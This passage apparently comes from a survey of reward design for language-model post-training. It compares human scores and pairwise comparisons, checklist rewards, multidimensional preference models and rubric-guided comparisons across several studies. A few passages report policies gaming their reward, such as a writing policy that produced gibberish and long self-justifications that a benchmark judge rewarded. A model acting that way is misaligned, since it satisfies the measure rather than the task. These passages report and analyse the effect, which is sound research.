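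Whitfill and Slocum doubt that how often people disagree about two texts shows how much the difference between them matters. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and nearly everyone would choose accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. Because both preferences are nearly unanimous, the Bradley–Terry model treats them as equally important. The rate of disagreement reflects how easy a difference is to see, which is often a poor guide to its importance.

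Pukdee and colleagues describe another case in which the scores don't measure the size of an improvement. Some developers create pairs by independently drawing one answer from a good source and one from a bad source for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, and an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad source. A stock phrase typical of the good source therefore raises the score whether or not it improves the answer.

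People's choices can also be circular. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent their preferences. In such cases, Wang and colleagues aim for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other, which they call the von Neumann winner. This policy always exists, though it may have to choose at random between several kinds of answer. But this approach still doesn't select the compromise candidate. In the example with three prompts, A is the von Neumann winner because it beats each of the other strategies two times in three.

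### Whether people compare better than they score

Asking for scores would avoid these problems if people could give accurate ones. Any two scores can be turned into a comparison, so scores would be at least as informative as comparisons if people scored items as accurately as they compared them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers estimated numbers, and others saw pairs and chose the item with the larger number. The researchers then converted the estimates into comparisons and counted the errors.

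| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time when comparing | Time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

On every task, people were faster and more accurate when comparing items than when scoring them. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. Someone may know that one pair of cities is farther apart than another without knowing either distance in miles.

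Comparison had a smaller advantage over rating on the two tasks without a correct answer, which are closer to judging a language model's writing. Workers who rated advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance disagreed in 31% of cases, while those who compared them disagreed in 29%. For the relevance of images to a search, the figures were 27% and 22%. A single comparison also provides less information than a score, so it is more useful only if its lower noise makes up for the difference. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

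Scores are also unreliable because people use scales differently. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers two reviewers who each score a different paper. If one reviewer is strict and the other generous, the worse paper may get the higher score, which is why some researchers keep only each reviewer's ranking. Group-relative training subtracts the average score, which removes the effect of constant strictness if the same person scores every answer to a prompt. But it doesn't correct for some people using the whole scale while others give everything a 5 or a 6.

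Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, analyze raters whose scores put answers in the right order on average but distort the distances between them. In one example, a rater turns a true value of $r$ into $r^2$, so mediocre answers get disproportionately low scores. When this distortion is extreme, comparisons have better guarantees than scores. But comparisons have no provable advantage if they are just as biased and noisy as the scores. Ji and colleagues therefore attribute the practical success of comparisons to people being less biased and uncertain when they compare answers than when they score them.

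Inaccurate scores can still be useful, however. If the rater in that example scored the three strategies in the earlier table, C's values would become 0.81, 0.81 and 0.64, for a total of 2.26. A's total would still be 2, so the distorted scores would lead to the right choice, even though perfect rankings led to the wrong one. A stronger distortion, such as $r^3$, would reduce C's total to 1.97, and A would win.

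Language models used as judges follow a similar pattern. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which concerns reward models for robots, comparisons tracked human preferences better than single scores did for every model tested. For the paper's own model, the correlation was 0.55 with comparisons and 0.42 with scores. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured how well two judge models agreed about which of six pieces of advice were better than the rest. For one kind of judgment, their agreement was 0.71 with direct comparisons and 0.36 with separate scores. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would therefore take about 1.6 comparisons or seven scores per answer. For overall quality, separate scores were already more reliable, at 0.59 for answers from one policy and 0.78 between policies. The more reliable format thus depends on what the judge assesses.

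### Adding sizes to comparisons

Zhao and colleagues suggest a compromise between the two formats, in which people call two answers a tie unless one is clearly better. In the example, suppose a difference of less than 0.25 counts as a tie and tied strategies split the point. C then ties with A on the first two prompts and with B on the third, and wins with 4.5 points to A's 3. The threshold has to suit the task, because a high threshold also hides small improvements that may be worth learning.

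They also point to a result from voting theory that a few numerical scores can make up for most of what comparisons leave out. With $m$ strategies, a number of scores proportional to $(\log m)^2$ is enough to keep the loss below a fixed factor that does not depend on $m$. In the example, if every prompt's worst strategy is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, people only need to score C on each prompt. Scoring could also mean flagging especially bad answers. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design scores that reflect what people value.

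Whitfill and Slocum have people compare two answers and say how much they would pay for the better one. Money is a familiar scale, and $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a 1. They collected such judgments on more than 25,000 pairs of answers from five labelers, who reported that each one took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. To allow for differences in generosity, they divide each labeler's amounts by that person's standard deviation. Their version of DPO then fits the amount $w$ instead of just the direction of the preference:

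$$\text{loss} = (s_A - s_B - w)^2$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores that DPO derives from the policy's probabilities.

In one test, labelers judged answers to three prompts and said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed only on those prompts. Training with amounts favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO, which uses only plain comparisons. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training with amounts favored the preferred model 92% of the time, and DPO did so 33% of the time. The amounts clearly contain extra information, but DPO still did far better than the theorem's worst case. However, three prompts leave little room for complicated trade-offs, and nobody had to pay, so labelers may have overstated what an improvement was worth.

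*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* uses ordinary ratings to measure how strong each preference is. It compares only hypotheses that the same scientist rated, which removes differences in strictness between scientists. The gap between the two ratings gives the strength of the preference and serves as a margin when the reward model is trained on the pair.

Numerical feedback helps with trade-offs between prompts only if the numbers mean the same thing on every prompt and the training algorithm preserves them. Rubric rewards usually run from 0 to 1 for each question, so a perfect answer about a film gets the same reward as a perfect answer about a drug dose. Standard GRPO loses more information because it divides by the group's standard deviation, the step that made the forecasting model overconfident. With only two answers per prompt, this division reduces the numerical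 reward to a comparison of which answer scored higher.

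## Experiments that compare feedback-based and preference-based training

Developers sometimes turn scores into comparisons by scoring two answers, labeling the higher-scoring one as preferred, and training on the pair with DPO. This lets them compare written criteria with preference-trained reward models using the same training algorithm, as *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* did in July 2025. *Rubrics as Rewards* had compared rubrics only with other ways of using a judge.

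### Checklists and reward models with the same algorithm

The method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), gives each request its own list of yes-or-no questions:

1. Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer the request, which produces samples of varying quality.
2. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reads the samples and lists the ways an answer could fail. It gives each item a weight from 0 to 100.
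3. The policy writes two new answers. The large model scores each answer on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and RLCF averages the scores.
4. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, the large model writes one. RLCF averages the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's score.
5. RLCF takes the weighted average over all items and keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

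Every checklist also includes a general item on whether the answer addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone. The researchers added it because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself.

Using sample answers in the first step improved the trained policy's score on IFEval. When the large model wrote checklists from the request alone, the policy scored 76.9, slightly below its score before training. With checklists based on failures in the sample answers, it scored 78.6.

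The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers kept the policy, the requests and DPO fixed and changed the source of the scores. Two sources were reward models trained on preference data: Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion). Another was the same 72-billion-parameter judge without the checklist, with nearly the same instructions and 25 scores per answer.

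In the table, InFoBench measures the share of a request's requirements that an answer meets, and FollowBench measures how often an answer meets all of them. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a language-model judge prefers the policy's answer to another model's. The table's Arena-Hard scores are adjusted for style, and its AlpacaEval scores for length.

| Source of scores | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
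|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |

(Skywork's four published IFEval scores actually average 76.4, which doesn't change the ranking.)

Only checklists improved all five results, but training with Skywork produced clearly higher scores on AlpacaEval and led by a smaller margin on Arena-Hard. The IFEval gain of 1.3 points is weak evidence because the researchers attribute small differences on that benchmark to noise. On InFoBench, ArmoRM nearly matched the checklists. The strongest result for checklists is on FollowBench, where both reward models made the policy worse. Checklists helped most with constraints on content, such as a request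 to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. The policy met these constraints 66.4% of the time after checklist training, compared with 60.0% before and 52.8% after training with Skywork.

The judge without a checklist is the most useful control because it uses the same large model as the judge with one. Its poor results show that the checklists contributed much of the gain. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages, so the pair gave DPO no preference to learn from. With a checklist, the judge gave them 95 and 0. On another request, Skywork made the opposite error and gave very different scores, 33 and 8, to two similarly good sentences containing the word "dense".

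Every arm used DPO except a distillation baseline, which imitated the large model's answers and did worse than the untrained policy on all five benchmarks. The study therefore compares sources of scores rather than training algorithms. It doesn't show how checklists would perform in online reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new answers and could exploit the judge's errors. The scoring models also differ in size, which may favor the checklists.

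The reward models predicted preferences better than the checklist scores did. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, Skywork picked the preferred answer for 89.9% of the difficult chat questions, compared with 80.7% for checklist scores. On reasoning questions, Skywork was correct 98.1% of the time and checklist scores 88.5%. A scorer can therefore match preference labels more often and still be less useful for training on some tasks.

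Scoring with checklists took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, while the DPO training took about three. Reducing the number of scores per item from 25 to five cut the scoring time to 40 hours and preserved much of the benefit, although the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Learning preferences in several dimensions

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report the most impressive recent result for preference-based training. They argue that ordinary reward models are weak because they produce a single score, which a policy can raise by improving whichever quality affects it most, even as other qualities decline. Their method, GPRL, still learns from preference data but keeps several dimensions of preference separate until late in the calculation.

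Its reward model represents an answer as an arrow in each of several planes, one plane per dimension. If the arrows for answers A and B in one plane have lengths $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ and angles $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, A's score against B is

$$s(A,B) = \ell_A\,\ell_B \sin(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

A positive score favors A. The model weights the dimensions according to the prompt, adds them up, and uses the logistic function to turn the total into a probability that A beats B. Unlike Bradley–Terry, this model can represent circular preferences. If A, B and C have arrows of length 1 at 240°, 120° and 0°, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of about 0.87.

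The policy writes eight answers to each prompt. In each dimension, GPRL averages an answer's scores against the other seven, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This gives a separate advantage for each dimension, and the total is

$$A_i = \lambda_1 A_{i,1} + \lambda_2 A_{i,2} + \dots + \lambda_k A_{i,k}$$

where $A_{i,l}$ is answer $i$'s advantage in dimension $l$, and $\lambda_l$ is the weight of that dimension for the prompt.

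Suppose there are two answers and three equally weighted dimensions. The first answer scores 0.05 on helpfulness, 0.05 on accuracy and −0.3 on a dimension that mostly tracks length. The second has the same scores with the signs reversed. Adding the raw scores gives −0.2 and 0.2, so the second, longer answer wins. After the division, every score is 1 or −1, and the first answer wins 1 to −1.

This is the same division that made the forecasting model overconfident. Here it stops one dimension from dominating, but it also magnifies dimensions in which the answers hardly differ, and the scores in those dimensions may be mostly noise.

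GPRL also tracks each dimension's share of the variation in scores. If these shares move too far from their values at the start of training, a controller lowers the weight of the dimensions whose shares have grown and strengthens the penalty for drifting from the original model.

For the main comparison, Umer and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and a three-dimensional one on the same preference data, both with 8 billion parameters. Each model then supplied rewards for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct online for three passes through the same prompts. GPRL, which used the three-dimensional model, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 14.59 points above GRPO with the Bradley–Terry model. Ordinary DPO reached 40.30%. With only one dimension, GPRL scored 44.21%, so the additional dimensions account for most of its lead.

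GPRL's lead over GRPO shrinks to 7.8 points without the length adjustment (48.33% against 40.51%), partly because GPRL's answers were about 15% shorter. The timing of the comparison also favored GPRL. The GRPO policy had peaked before the third epoch and was already getting worse, so stopping it earlier would have narrowed the gap. But resisting such a decline is one of GPRL's main advantages. Turning off its controller lowered its score by 3.67 points at the third epoch and 8.65 at the fifth.

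The differences on other benchmarks are in the same direction but smaller. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, GPRL scored 8.33 out of 10 and GRPO scored 7.69. On WildBench, GPRL scored 37.98, SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO) scored 37.05, and GRPO scored 35.41.

AlpacaEval here measures GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, so the experiment shows that GPRL is a better way to learn preferences, which may or may not make answers more accurate. The experiment can't show whether preferences are a better source of reward than rubrics, because every reward model in it learned from preference data.

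### Pairwise judgments as rewards for writing

Creative writing seems well suited to comparisons, since readers can often say which of two stories they prefer without being able to write a checklist for a good one. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to make such comparisons and used its judgments as online rewards.

Their judge reads two texts, writes down principles that suit the request, criticizes both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The team first trained it on examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose verdicts matched human preferences. They then used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 pairs of mostly Chinese texts, rewarding the judge for giving the preferred text the higher score.

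To train the writing policy, the system generates 16 texts for a request and picks one at random as the reference. A text gets an advantage of 1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise, regardless of the margin. This takes about 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. If at least 13 of the 16 results are the same, the system skips the request, because an unusually good or bad reference provides little information about the other texts.

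Jia and colleagues compared this with GRPO and a scalar reward model, starting both runs from Qwen3-32B-Base.

| Training | WritingBench | In-house test | Average length | Length of self-justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
| Scalar reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

The two tests ranked the policies differently. The policy trained with the scalar reward model scored higher on WritingBench, but some of its texts were gibberish, and its responses often ended with long explanations of how well they met the request. WritingBench's judge apparently rewarded such texts. The in-house test was less vulnerable to this problem. It used a reward model trained on preferences for the test's own prompts, and its scores agreed closely with human ratings.

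The gap was much smaller when training started from a model already fine-tuned for writing. The policy trained with the scalar model still scored higher on WritingBench (8.77 to 8.68), and the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored higher on the in-house test (3.93 to 3.69). People compared the two policies on 166 requests. They preferred the one trained with the pairwise judge 28 times and the other 18 times, and called the remaining 120 ties. The difference between 28 and 18 could easily be chance.

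The experiment compares two complete training setups, so it does not isolate the effect of comparisons. The two runs used different algorithms, and the scalar model was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, including 30,000 about writing. The scalar model correctly predicted preferences for 64.7% of pairs of creative texts, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge. As in the checklist study, the more accurate scorer did not clearly lead to better training results.

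A more controlled comparison suggests that how verdicts are converted into rewards also matters. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a scalar reward model and a judge that writes out its reasoning, using the same preference data and the same 3-billion-parameter starting model. The judge was much better at ranking answers, but policies trained with it improved little more than those trained with the scalar model. When the judge was used for training, the reward was the probability it assigned to its final verdict. After a judge has written out its reasoning, that probability is often close to 0 or 1 even if the two answers are nearly equal.

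Wang and colleagues instead rewarded each answer for the number of other answers in its group that it beat. The win rate rose from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard. This reward is a Borda count, so it still ignores the size of each win. But an answer that beats six of seven others gets more reward than one that beats four, which comparing each answer with a single random reference can't guarantee.

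### Rubrics, comparisons and scalar rewards side by side

A rubric can also guide comparisons between answers. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach against a scalar reward model and a rubric that scores answers separately, changing only the reward and keeping the policy and training data fixed. To compare two answers, the judge first lists their differences and uses them to write weighted criteria. It then gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each criterion, and a program takes the weighted average.

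| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | Rubric, separate scores | Rubric, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging creative writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
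| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Rubric-guided comparisons had the highest average score, but JudgeMark alone accounted for almost three quarters of their lead over the scalar model. The differences on IFEval and the factual questions were tiny, and the scalar model did better on EQ-Bench. Some of the lead may also come from the size of the judge, which has 235 billion parameters. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step.

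*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared more kinds of reward and also kept the judge fixed. All the runs below trained Qwen3-8B on the same 2,560 requests for 480 steps, with eight answers per request.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| One score per criterion | 72.3 | 36.9 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
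| Comparisons of whole answers | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 |
| Comparisons on each criterion | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 |

The last row is the full method, MatrixReward. For each criterion, it calculates what share of the other seven answers an answer beats, with ties counting as half. It then adjusts the rubric's original weights, favoring criteria that separate the current answers and don't duplicate one another. The best results on each criterion define an ideal answer, and the worst results define the opposite extreme. With $D^+$ as an answer's distance from the ideal and $D^-$ as its distance from the other extreme, the reward for quality is

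$$r = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

In one group of eight love poems, the best poem won between 82% and 93% of its comparisons on each of the four criteria and got a reward of 0.95, while the weakest got 0.07. Replacing the reward formula with a weighted average of the same win rates lowered the average benchmark score from 63.0 to 59.8.

The second and fourth rows are the most directly comparable because both use MatrixReward's weights and formula. Replacing separate scores with comparisons added 13 points on AlpacaEval and four on Arena-Hard, but less than two on WildBench and WritingBench. The gains were largest on the benchmarks with the same format as the reward, since AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard count wins against another model's answers, while the other two score each answer on its own. The same Qwen model judged answers in training and on all four benchmarks, so part of the improvement may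 come from a closer fit to that model's preferences.

Comparing answers on each criterion took 112 judge calls per group of answers and 2 billion tokens in total. Comparing whole answers took 28 calls per group and 0.58 billion tokens, while scoring each answer separately took eight calls per group and 0.07 billion tokens. Shen and colleagues also tried requesting all the verdicts on a pair in a single call, which used 74% fewer tokens than separate calls and lowered the average score by only 0.8 points.

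### How the benchmark affects the verdict

In the RLCF study, checklists did best on benchmarks that count how many requirements an answer meets, such as FollowBench, but Skywork, a scalar reward model, did best on those where a judge picks the answer it prefers, such as AlpacaEval. These results are more mixed than Chen and colleagues suggest in their survey of rubrics, which cites the study as evidence that checklists consistently outperform scalar reward models.

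Each kind of benchmark also misses the typical weakness of the reward it resembles. A benchmark that counts wins would rate strategy A above the compromise C in the three-prompt example, so it would not reveal the loss that the impossibility theorem describes. A benchmark that checks requirements can miss the same false or irrelevant additions that a rubric can miss.

Combining several kinds of reward may avoid the need to choose between them. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) average a rubric score, a judge's overall rating and the pass rate of small programs that check exact constraints. Before training, language models write the rubrics and programs from the prompts alone, so the method needs no preference data. All four policies they trained improved on both IFEval and Arena-Hard. Qwen3-4B, for example, rose from 83.4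 to 86.5 on IFEval and from 14.7 to 22.0 on Arena-Hard. These gains are relative to each model before training, so they don't show that the combination beats a preference-trained reward model.

In the same study, the combined score with a 35-billion-parameter judge was right 85.1% of the time on the labeled answers in RewardBench v2, compared with 84.1% for a newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. The combined score was better on exact instructions (71.0% against 66.2%) and mathematics (88.1% against 77.6%), while Skywork was better on safety (96.7% against 92.2%) and on recognizing relevant answers (98.4% against 82.7%).

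None of these studies rewards a policy for what happens when someone runs or uses its output, so they provide little evidence about execution feedback or users' reactions. The table therefore covers only written criteria and preferences. The Span-KTO experiments also didn't include a preference-trained reward model.

| Approach | Input needed | Cost of scoring | What the reward measures | Where it won |
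|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Many labeled comparisons | Low, one pass through a trained model per answer | Predicted preference as one number | AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard against checklists; EQ-Bench against rubrics |
| Reward model with several dimensions (GPRL) | Many labeled comparisons | About the same as a scalar model | Predicted preference in several learned dimensions | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench against a scalar model |
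| Pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | About 10,000 labeled pairs | A written critique for each of about 15 comparisons per group | Which of two texts is better | The in-house writing test, but not WritingBench |
| Checklist scores with DPO (RLCF) | Requests, sample answers and a strong judge | High, 25 scores per item | How well an answer meets the listed requirements | IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench against two reward models |
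| Rubric with separate scores | A rubric and a judge | Eight calls for eight answers if the judge gives one overall score | How well each answer meets the criteria | IFEval, IFScale and JudgeMark against a scalar model |
| Rubric with comparisons | A rubric, or principles for writing one, and a judge | Up to 112 calls for eight answers | Which answer is better on each criterion | Highest average in both 2026 comparisons of reward formats |
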